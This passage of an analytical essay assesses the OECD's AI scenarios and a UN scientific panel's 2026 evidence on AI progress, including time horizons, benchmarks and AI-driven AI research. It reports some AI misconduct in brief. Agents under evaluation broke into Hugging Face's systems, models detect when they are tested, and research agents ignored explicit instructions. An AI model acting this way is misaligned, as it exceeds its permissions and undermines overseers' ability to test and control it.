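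The OECD team's main mistake was its choice of doubling time. It used the long-run trend of seven months, but according to Faisal, the new METR data show a doubling every 3.6 months. From a start of 137 minutes, a steady doubling every 3.6 months gives about 110,000 hours by mid-2030, which exceeds the result for "accelerates" without any acceleration. The starting pace therefore mattered at least as much as the four assumptions about how the pace would change, but the team used only one value for it.

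They were not unusually cautious. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

### Mathematics

AI progress in mathematics exceeded the scenarios by even more. Hobbs and colleagues recorded a rise in scores on the FrontierMath benchmark from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, which they called steady progress. The best score on the benchmark's hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

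In 2026 AI systems went beyond answering prepared questions and did research, where nobody knows the answer in advance. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the 1970s. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the forum user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

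In the "slows" scenario, AI reasons at the level of a researcher in structured fields by 2030. In mathematics, AI reached that level about four years early. Its mathematical results fit better with "continues", where AI outclasses experts in many forms of structured reasoning, and with parts of "accelerates". The team took seriously in 2025 the view that AI systems mainly memorise and recombine their training data, but these results count against it because AI could not have memorised a proof that did not yet exist.

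### What still lagged behind

Mathematics and programming are also the fields where a computer can most easily check an answer. AI did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR had AI systems design new evaluations, but its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI did improve at designing evaluations, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest systems.

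Results from real workplaces support this. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six systems on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The two systems named in the title led Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time, so their weak results were not due to a poor choice of systems.

The gap may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at an 80% success rate and found that METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as those based on work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those based on work inside Google. At those ratios, a nominal eight-hour horizon would mean about a quarter of an hour of real work. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the METR-style figures from another index, but OpenAI also reported that its models did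 worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

No single scenario therefore fits 2026. AI was ahead of "accelerates" on software tasks with checkable results, at or beyond "continues" in mathematics, and probably closer to "slows" in work that depends on judgement. There was also early evidence of the mechanism behind "accelerates". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised a METR finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

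The main scenarios could not have captured this pattern, because the team assumed that different abilities would keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. The variants come closer. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", AI gets much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning but fails to generalise. The team classed this variant under "stalls" and raised only the problem-solving score, from 2 to 3. They were right about which abilities would pull ahead, but greatly underestimated how far those abilities would advance.

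### Can governments use scenarios without odds?

The four scenarios arguably exclude almost nothing, since they range from no progress to AI that surpasses people. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of them. That is a low standard to meet, because evidence can seldom rule out anything about a technology five years ahead. Hobbs and colleagues also don't define how likely an outcome has to be to count as plausible.

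The OECD gave the scenarios no probabilities because it judged the uncertainty too great. The nine experts had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed with one another, so a figure such as 15% would have implied more precision than their judgments supported. Probabilities might also have led governments to plan only for the most likely scenario. Events in 2026 lend some support to the decision. The experts' expectations had centred on "slows" and "continues", so the OECD would probably have given low odds to the kind of progress that then happened in software and mathematics.

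A second defence is that governments can look for policies that work in every scenario. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes scenarios as a way to find a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions. *AI Scenarios 2030*, also from the UK government, sets out five scenarios across three paths for AI capabilities (slowed, continued and taken off). It also varies other factors, including adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries. The OECD paper is less useful for this purpose because it contains no policies to test, and its advice to governments is to consider the full range.

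Many decisions require probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 billion dollars and would prevent 20 billion dollars of damage, but only if progress accelerates. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. A government that knows only that acceleration is plausible can't tell whether to buy it, so officials will guess the probability themselves, probably with less expertise than the people the OECD interviewed.

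The objection is therefore stronger than the defence, although great uncertainty is a good argument against a single number. The team could have asked each of the nine experts for a range and published them all, to show how much the experts disagreed and how unsure each was. The executive summary reports that the experts were very uncertain and ruled out none of the scenarios. The team could at least have added which outcomes the experts expected.

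Interim markers would have helped even more. The formulas in the annex imply horizons of about 15, 25 and 36 hours in October 2027 for "slows", "continues" and "accelerates", far enough apart to begin to distinguish the scenarios. With a table of such values, a government could have seen by early 2026 that software was leaving the projected range. The OECD does not appear to have revised the scenarios since February, so in December 2026 they still include a stall at the 2025 level as a plausible future.

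## The UN panel's 2026 evidence on the pace of AI progress

The UN panel's preliminary report, published five months after the OECD scenarios, mainly covers past progress. It doesn't set out alternative paths for AI capabilities or forecast what AI will be able to do by 2030. The panel concluded that AI improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". There is strong evidence that progress has not slowed, but the case for acceleration rests on two data series that sped up in 2024. The size and cause of that change are less certain than the panel's chart suggests.

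### Four wordings of one claim

The members wrote about acceleration in several places, with varying confidence.

| Wording in the report | Where it appears | Evidence cited there |
|---|---|---|
| "rapid, and in some areas accelerating" progress | Executive summary | None |
| "Empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities" | Opening chapter | METR's paper on time horizons |
| "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating" | Findings on AI science | An Epoch AI report and METR's time-horizon page |
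| "exponential acceleration of the technology" | Long-term outlook | None |

The executive summary of the United Nations report has the most accurate wording on acceleration, because the evidence for it comes from only some areas. The opening chapter presents acceleration as a measured fact, but the paper it cites doesn't support that claim well. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, steady exponential growth described models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this result supports fast progress but not acceleration in the strict sense.

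### Benchmarks and software flaws

The panel's evidence begins with three benchmarks. Over roughly the same period, the leading systems gained 37 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and 69 on FrontierMath (excluding its hardest tier), and came close to saturating GPQA Diamond. Gains this large are hard to reconcile with a slowdown, although neither figure measures the overall pace of AI progress.

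The members also reported that AI agents' success rate on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. They also cited the Firefox browser, in which Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. They call this a surge of 1,000%, though their figures give an increase of at least 1,300%. The Firefox figures are useful evidence because they don't depend on a benchmark. But many of these flaws had been in the code for years, and Mozilla can only clear that backlog once, so the jump is weak evidence of the trend.

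The panel's comparison of adoption speeds is weaker evidence. The panel compares the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users with the roughly 15 years the World Wide Web took to reach a billion. The Web's threshold is ten times as high, and ChatGPT's users already had internet access.

### How the Epoch index works

To look for acceleration, the members needed a scale that covers several years, and they used the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), one of the two sources for the panel's main claim, gives the formula for a similar index in mathematics:

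p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all known results. The main index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks.

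Epoch sets the index's scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. METR's time horizon was about 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 137 minutes for GPT-5, so the 20-point difference between these models corresponds to a time horizon about seven times as long.

### How Epoch found the 2024 break

In the panel's chart, the index rises by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The panel took the chart from a short analysis by Epoch AI.

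1. They scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025.
2. They kept only the models that had beaten every earlier one, which left 17.
3. They fitted a line with a single bend to these 17 points, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend.
4. They chose the date that gave the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024.

The fitted line has the form I(t) = I₀ + s₁t + (s₂ − s₁) × max(0, t − T), where T is the date of the bend and s₁ and s₂ are the yearly gains before and after it. Epoch has since corrected its fitting method and now reports yearly gains of 8.3 and 15.5 points. The panel's chart uses the older figures, but the difference is negligible.

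A bent line will always fit at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. The researchers therefore used two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. Both favoured the bend, by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. When the researchers resampled their data 2,000 times, the bent line won about 90% of the time on the first measure and 80% on the second. The resampling also gave a range for each estimate:

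| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before the bend, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Gain after the bend, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The panel left these intervals out of its chart, which shows the pace of progress nearly doubling in a particular month. The data are also consistent with an increase of a third that began a year earlier.

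The slower period is less certain than the faster one. By the scores in Epoch's table, only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the bend. Three of those six date from December 2021 and January 2022, and Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023. The best score rose by only about 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so part of the later acceleration may be a recovery from an unusually slow year. However, Epoch says that excluding the pre-2023 models does not substantially change its conclusions.

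### The shorter doubling time

The other half of the chart covers METR's time horizon. Its doubling time falls from 6.6 to 4.6 months in October 2024, making growth about 43% faster. The data end in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was estimated at just under five hours, with an interval from less than two hours to more than 20 hours.

The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR published a revised set of tasks (METR, 2026). This reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (about 5.4 months to 4.3), while the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The reduction from changing the tasks is about half as large as the reduction in doubling time shown in the panel's chart.

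Two months later, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, because the best models could now do most of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. If a series grows for 14 months with a doubling time of 4.6 months, lowering its last value by 20% lengthens the doubling time to about 5.1 months.

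These adjustments do not remove the acceleration. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks hardly affects the doubling time. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong.

### One change of speed, or continuing acceleration?

A line with one bend describes a technology that changed speed once and then kept its new speed, whereas "potentially accelerating" suggests that the speed is still rising. Epoch's researchers had compared the bend only with a straight line and left the comparison with smooth exponential growth for later work. When describing the index's method, Epoch AI also acknowledged that a single bend is a simplification and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

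Epoch's April report, which the panel cites beside its claim, tested this more thoroughly. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. They fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions against later data, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

Three of the measures (the main index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI separately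 estimated gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, but it used the same index, so its estimate adds little confirmation.

The jump may explain why the estimated bend comes before the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, after the end of the bend's 90% interval. A line that cannot jump has to start rising early to reach a sudden increase, which could have moved the estimated bend earlier. Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, though, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already raised the record by four points in May 2024.

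The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect.

All three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch's researchers warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. The panel's members cited Epoch but did not repeat this warning beside their claim. They expressed doubt about whether AI had accelerated at all, while Epoch's researchers were confident that it had in some fields and unsure about the rest.

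The index has since kept rising at about its faster pace. The best model in Epoch's data, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in use by September 2026, scored 166, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Over those ten months, the record would have reached about 167 at the faster pace of 15.5 points a year, but only about 161 at the pre-2024 rate. METR's measure sped up again, to a doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's account of the November data. The two series agreed in the panel's chart but have diverged since, perhaps partly because METR added longer tasks.

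### Trajectories without dates

The members also described where AI was heading, in three stages.

| Stage | What the members expect |
|---|---|
| Short term | Larger general-purpose models, mainstream use of reasoning models, early agents doing real-world tasks |
| Medium term | Models that can simulate the world and reason about causes, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for examining models, established governance |
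| Long term | Self-organising and self-improving agents, exponential acceleration, AI as an economic actor, convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology |

None of the stages has a date or a probability, so nobody can later check whether the forecast was right. Much of the short-term stage had already arrived when the report came out, since the members describe the shift to agents as under way. The medium-term stage includes "established governance frameworks", which is a hope about governments rather than a finding about technology.

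The panel's outlook also describes only one path, which leads to self-improving systems. The OECD team had included a stall and a slowdown among its scenarios, and Bengio had told governments in June that they were overlooking the range of directions AI could take.

The members identify a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data as a constraint on AI progress. They cite *AI Horizons*, a study that the AI Alliance Network published in November 2025 after consulting more than 270 researchers from 36 countries. The study covered the next ten years, so the members had at least one time frame they could have used.

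The panel's members do not estimate when either shortage would slow progress, or by how much. They write that developers increasingly work around the lack of data by training models on synthetic data or on feedback from programs that check answers, and by letting models compute for longer before they respond. The large cloud companies' yearly investment rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. The members write both that shortages hamper steady progress and that progress has not slowed. Both can be true if AI would otherwise have improved even faster, but the members do not say whether they mean this.

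### Why measurement lags

The panel's members argue that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, which creates the evidence dilemma. Some of their reasons are familiar problems with benchmarks: saturation, memorised answers and models that can detect when they are being tested. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to prevent memorisation, but this makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. Developers also design most safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Methods for testing agents that carry out long tasks with tools, or work alongside other agents, are still underdeveloped.

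Only some of these problems distort the measured pace of progress. If memorised answers raise every model's score by the same amount, the scores are too high but still show the correct trend. The trend is distorted when the error changes over time, for example if newer models recognise tests more often than older ones. The members do not make this distinction, although it matters for their claim about acceleration.

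METR's own page illustrates the lag. Testing one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 METR had no published horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On 8 May, the date of the version the panel cites, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The panel's members wrote that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the trend continued. Sixteen hours is only two working days, so the measure behind this forecast could hardly have confirmed it. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

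The members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggest three responses. Evaluators could test how well models carry out tasks in changing environments. Researchers could examine the inside of models for signs of dishonesty. Developers and governments could track how systems behave after release. The second and third depend largely on access to models or usage data that companies hold, and the panel has no power to demand either.

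### What a yearly report can keep up with

Over 12 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.5 at the older doubling time of 6.6 months and about 6 at the newer one of 4.6 months.

The delay is longer than a year because the data are already old at publication. The panel's time-horizon chart ends in late 2025. If the 2027 report also comes out in July, governments will have relied on this chart until its newest data were up to 19 months old.

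| Period | Doubling every 6.6 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, from the end of the data to publication | 2.1 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
| 12 months, one annual cycle | 3.5 times | 6.1 times | 10 times |
| 19 months, from the end of the data to July 2027 | 7.4 times | 18 times | 39 times |

This is the worst case for how out of date the panel's evidence could be. Its benchmark chart runs into spring 2026, and findings about schools or hospitals do not go out of date as quickly as measurements of AI's time horizon in software. A growth rate also stays useful for longer than a level, because a minister can update an old figure with simple arithmetic if the doubling time stays the same. The panel could help by printing the date of the last measurement beside each claim, with a range for the doubling time.

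### Shared sources and people

The UN panel, the OECD team and the International AI Safety Report all describe rapid progress, but their assessments are not independent. The panel's three charts on benchmarks, acceleration and investment use Epoch AI data, and both the panel and the OECD projections use METR's time horizons. An error in Epoch AI's or METR's data would therefore affect both the UN and OECD assessments.

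The Safety Report is also one of the panel's main sources and appears twice in the reference list. The panel cites it on continued progress in capabilities, the surprise at AI's results in the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, companies' control over safety tests, and the evidence dilemma. The panel's warning of an evidence dilemma therefore repeats Bengio and colleagues' argument rather than supporting it independently.

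The people involved also overlap, beyond Bengio's role in all three assessments. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, reports that several members of its community contributed to the panel's report. Another Mila researcher, Sören Mindermann, was scientific adviser to the chair of the Safety Report. The UK's AI Security Institute serves as the Safety Report's secretariat, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine experts. The Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 (Vietnam Investment Review, 2026), the same day as the OECD scenarios.

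Agreement between two assessments is stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and each assessment gives the right answer four times in five. One assessment in favour raises the probability to 80%. A second, fully independent one raises it to 94%, but if the second merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. The actual assessments fall somewhere between these two cases, since each had its own writers and reviewers.

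Some overlap is hard to avoid, because few organisations measure frontier AI carefully, and ignoring the best data would not improve the panel's report. Epoch and METR also use different methods, but they test many of the same models, largely on the kind of work that developers train them for. Both measures could therefore rise together without an equal gain in wider ability, which would fit the weak results in Hong's trial on real work tasks.

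### Criticism and later briefs

Published criticism has focused more on how the panel chose and described its evidence than on the growth rates. Tucker and colleagues objected to the panel's reliance on developers and groups close to them. This objection only partly applies to the chart of acceleration, because Epoch and METR are not AI developers, though they can test only the models that companies let them use.

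Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the panel's definition of AI for obscuring the people who design and train these systems, compared with earlier OECD and EU wording. The objection also applies to the panel's outlook, which describes AI as moving from stage to stage almost by itself. Companies decide how much to spend on computing power and which abilities to train, and governments can influence both. A forecast that leaves out these decisions makes the pace look more inevitable than it is. The panel does not appear to have answered either criticism in public.

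The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about loss of control of AI, a subject Ressa had not listed in June. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concludes that safeguards "are not advancing at the pace of capabilities" but gives no rate for either. The members added that speed was only part of the problem, because safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

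The brief appeared about two months after the breach, so the panel can respond to events much faster than its annual cycle suggests. However, it published the brief as an unedited advance version, and working that quickly leaves less time for review. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes another brief, published in November, on how countries can build their own capacity to use AI. Neither the November brief nor the earlier one appears to update the growth rates from July, although METR's newer data had already suggested that the 4.6-month doubling time was too long.

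## What both bodies say about AI speeding up AI research

AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, is the most direct reason to think that progress could keep getting faster. The UN panel and the OECD team both raised it in 2026, the panel as two entries in a list and the OECD team as one of the drivers of its "accelerates" scenario. Neither estimated how large the effect might be, although simple arithmetic gives some idea.

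### How the loop works

Developers already use AI to build AI, so the loop starts from ordinary work:

1. A developer trains a new model.
2. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and analyse results.
3. The research goes faster, so the next model arrives sooner or is better than it would otherwise have been.
4. Researchers hand that model a larger part of the work, and the cycle repeats.

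The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a raw model into a usable one. The full version of AI speeding up AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic stressed in June 2026 that nobody had achieved this yet, but warned that it could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

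A loop of this kind does not guarantee acceleration. If a tool makes researchers 20% faster and then never improves, progress settles at the new pace. The pace keeps rising only if each new model helps more than the one before, by enough to outweigh any increase in the difficulty of the research.

Suppose each generation of AI makes research 10% faster than the last. If the next equally large improvement takes 5% more work, it arrives in about 95% of the time the previous one took (1.05/1.10), and progress accelerates. If it takes 15% more work, it arrives in about 105% of the time (1.15/1.10), and progress slows even though AI helps more with every generation.

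### Where the loop can get stuck

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Let s be the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that share becomes. If the parts follow one another, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Making half the work ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The figures below illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any company.

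| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share goes ten times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Very large gains appear only when AI takes over nearly all tasks, so the last few that need people strongly limit the speedup. The formula understates the gains in one respect, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If code took almost no effort to produce, they would probably write more of it and test ideas they now skip.

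Computing power is a bottleneck that better software cannot easily remove. Even if an AI system proposed experiments a hundred times as fast as people do, each experiment would still need chips to run on. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms produced 5% to 40% of the gains in language prediction between 2012 and 2023, with the rest coming from more computing power and data and larger models. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic work and changed nothing else, total progress on that measure would be only 5% to 40% faster.

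Researchers disagree about how much computing power it takes to find better algorithms. One analysis in the OECD paper found that the most important recent methods bring little benefit in small systems, so researchers would need large experiments to discover them. Another found that limits on computing power were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Energy is a related constraint, because faster programming does little to speed up power station construction. The power used for frontier training runs grew 2.3-fold each year from 2011 to 2025, and the OECD team expects supply to begin limiting further growth around 2030.

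Ideas may also become harder to find. The team cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law held for decades because the industry kept adding people. AI systems could add to AI research effort in the same way, but even a huge increase might only keep progress steady.

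### The UN panel's two entries

The United Nations report covers AI speeding up AI research in its chapter on AI agents, as one of nine risks, opportunities and needs. It bases this entry on two benchmarks.

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues built RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and gave human researchers and AI agents the same tasks under different time limits. The agents outperformed the humans with limits of up to two hours, but the agents' success rate fell when the limit was eight hours. The humans therefore made better use of the extra time, which matters because real research projects last for months.

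MLE-Bench tests AI systems on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best model for a given dataset. A system succeeds in a competition if its entry would have earned at least a bronze medal. The panel's members wrote that frontier systems were steadily improving on the benchmark, but gave no scores. According to *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary that seems to be machine-generated, the best success rate rose from 16.9% when the benchmark launched to 64.4% in February 2026.

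The members called these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because AI had improved since publication. That is fair for the two benchmarks but less fair for research as a whole, because both benchmarks set a fixed goal and let a computer score the result. Research also involves choosing questions worth asking and noticing when an approach has failed, which are much harder to test this way.

In the other entry, on computer code, the members wrote that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and that this creates a feedback loop that "some forecasters" expect to accelerate progress. They added that faster progress would make people more likely to lose control of systems that might eventually outsmart them.

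The members didn't name or cite any of the forecasters, so a reader cannot tell whether "some forecasters" means a small minority or most of the people who study the question. They also didn't give a date or probability, although more specific predictions were available. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he expected an automated AI researcher by 2028, but the head of an AI company has reasons to predict rapid success.

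The panel's members wrote in their chapter on economics that bottlenecks in production and innovation can hold back even very capable systems. They could have briefly made the same point about AI research, but they also left it out here.

The omission may have contributed to a mistake elsewhere in the United Nations report. The main text says automated laboratories collect more than ten times as much data from experiments on new materials, but the executive summary describes this as a tenfold increase in the speed of discovering materials. If collecting data takes half the time needed for discovery, collecting it ten times as fast makes discovery only about 1.8 times as fast.

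### Whose code the 75% covers

The 75% figure appears to cover Google alone, although the term "AI developers" suggests the whole industry. The only source the panel's members cite for it is a post of 22 April 2026 by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about the company's cloud conference. The figure also comes from a company that sells AI coding tools. Most of Google's engineers work on products other than frontier models, so the share among those who build its AI could be higher or lower.

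Hobbs and colleagues cited a different figure, an estimate that AI wrote 29% of the Python code that US programmers produced in December 2024. That estimate covers one programming language in one country and predates Pichai's post by sixteen months, so the two figures do not form a trend.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a researcher's time, and AI does three quarters of it instantly. That removes 30% of the work, so the formula gives a speed-up of 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times. The real gain would be smaller if people had to read and correct the AI's code, and larger if AI also helped with the other 60% of the work.

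### Three trials with opposite results

The OECD team cited randomised trials as evidence on speed itself. These trials assign access to AI at random, by person or by task, so the groups are comparable and a difference in output probably comes from the tool.

Cui and colleagues tested an AI coding assistant with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large US company. Those given the assistant completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The result is realistic because the developers were doing their normal jobs.

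Borg and colleagues worked with 151 people, most of them professional programmers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and others then extended that code without AI. Those who used AI took about 30% less time, and their code was no harder to maintain.

Becker and colleagues at METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Hobbs and colleagues call them "experienced AI developers", which is misleading because they were not a group of AI researchers.

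The three results use different units, so the table converts them to tasks per hour, then applies the formula to a research team that spends half its time on programming.

| Trial | Reported result | Tasks per hour, compared with no AI | Pace of the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more tasks | 1.26 times | 12% faster |
| Borg and colleagues | 30% less time | 1.43 times | 18% faster |
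| Becker and colleagues | 20% more time | 0.83 times | 9% slower |

Even with the best of these results, the whole team would speed up by less than a fifth. The OECD team wrote that the reason for the disagreement was still under study. Part of the reason may be that people who know a large project well gain less from an AI assistant and have to correct more of its work.

All three trials tested general software development with tools from early 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how agents affect AI researchers' work in late 2026. The participants' mistaken beliefs in the METR trial are more likely to remain relevant. If skilled people can misjudge whether AI tools speed up or slow down their own work, governments should be cautious about staff surveys and executives' impressions, which supply much of what outsiders know about AI research automation.

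### AI research in the "accelerates" scenario

In the "accelerates" scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this to a combination of three causes: further growth in computing power and training, new breakthroughs, and growing contributions from AI coding assistants. They write that AI could contribute by finding better algorithms on its own, helping engineers test their ideas sooner, or producing training data for later models.

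AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is an existing example of AI contributing to AI research. It generates many candidate algorithms, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It has improved several algorithms that AI systems use, but it works only where a program can score each candidate. The same limit applies to MLE-Bench.

The OECD team also set out the objections, which are that computing power, energy and ideas are bottlenecks and that AI may lack the originality to advance a field. Its account is much fuller than the UN panel's, but it is uneven. An annex lists the use of AI in AI development as one of three major uncertainties, yet has sections on only the other two.

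The team also assumed that progress accelerates, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. It did not say how much of the 10% comes from AI doing research and how much from the other causes. The formula can show what would be required for AI research automation to account for all of it.

Under the team's assumption, software reaches its sixteenth doubling by mid-2030. That doubling takes 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the time the first one took, so progress must be almost five times as fast as in 2025. To reach that speed, AI would need to take over about 79% of the research work if its share took no time, or 88% if it did its share ten times as fast as people. Both figures hold only if each doubling needs the same amount of work. If ideas became harder to find, AI's share would have to be higher.

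The "Accelerates" scenario would therefore be hard to reach if AI speeding up AI research were its only cause. A government could track whether AI's share of research work is approaching four fifths, which would be much more useful than being told that acceleration is plausible.

### Later evidence from 2026

By 2026, researchers had begun to test AI on open-ended research, where no program can score the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of strong but unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the answers. The graders also knew the questions thoroughly, which is often not true of overworked conference reviewers.

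The researchers did this with two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The research team writes in AI as Normal Technology that the agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be.

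Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh on a rival answer to their own question, but the pattern fits other evidence. METR (2026) examined the speed records for training NanoGPT, a small language model, and found four between late 2025 and early 2026 that credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. They included faster low-level code for chips, which is useful but far from a new way of training.

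The case for a larger effect rests mostly on engineering. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argued that AI had already automated a major component of AI research, because it now writes code and increasingly tests and checks it. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has inside knowledge and a stake in the answer. His claim is compatible with the result of Kirgis and colleagues, since AI can automate engineering, a major component of research, while people still choose the direction.

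Anthropic disputes even that remaining limit. The company says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in incremental work between major changes of method, according to The Decoder. If this is accurate, s is already high for routine research at one company. But the figure excludes the major changes, and it gives trivial and crucial decisions equal weight.

AI's advances in mathematics in 2026 are a reason not to treat the two rejections as evidence that AI permanently lacks originality. Proofs are easy to check, but testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment, and the result can still be unclear. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that in mid-2026, AI was speeding up the engineering much more than the choice of what to try.

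### Signs that governments could watch

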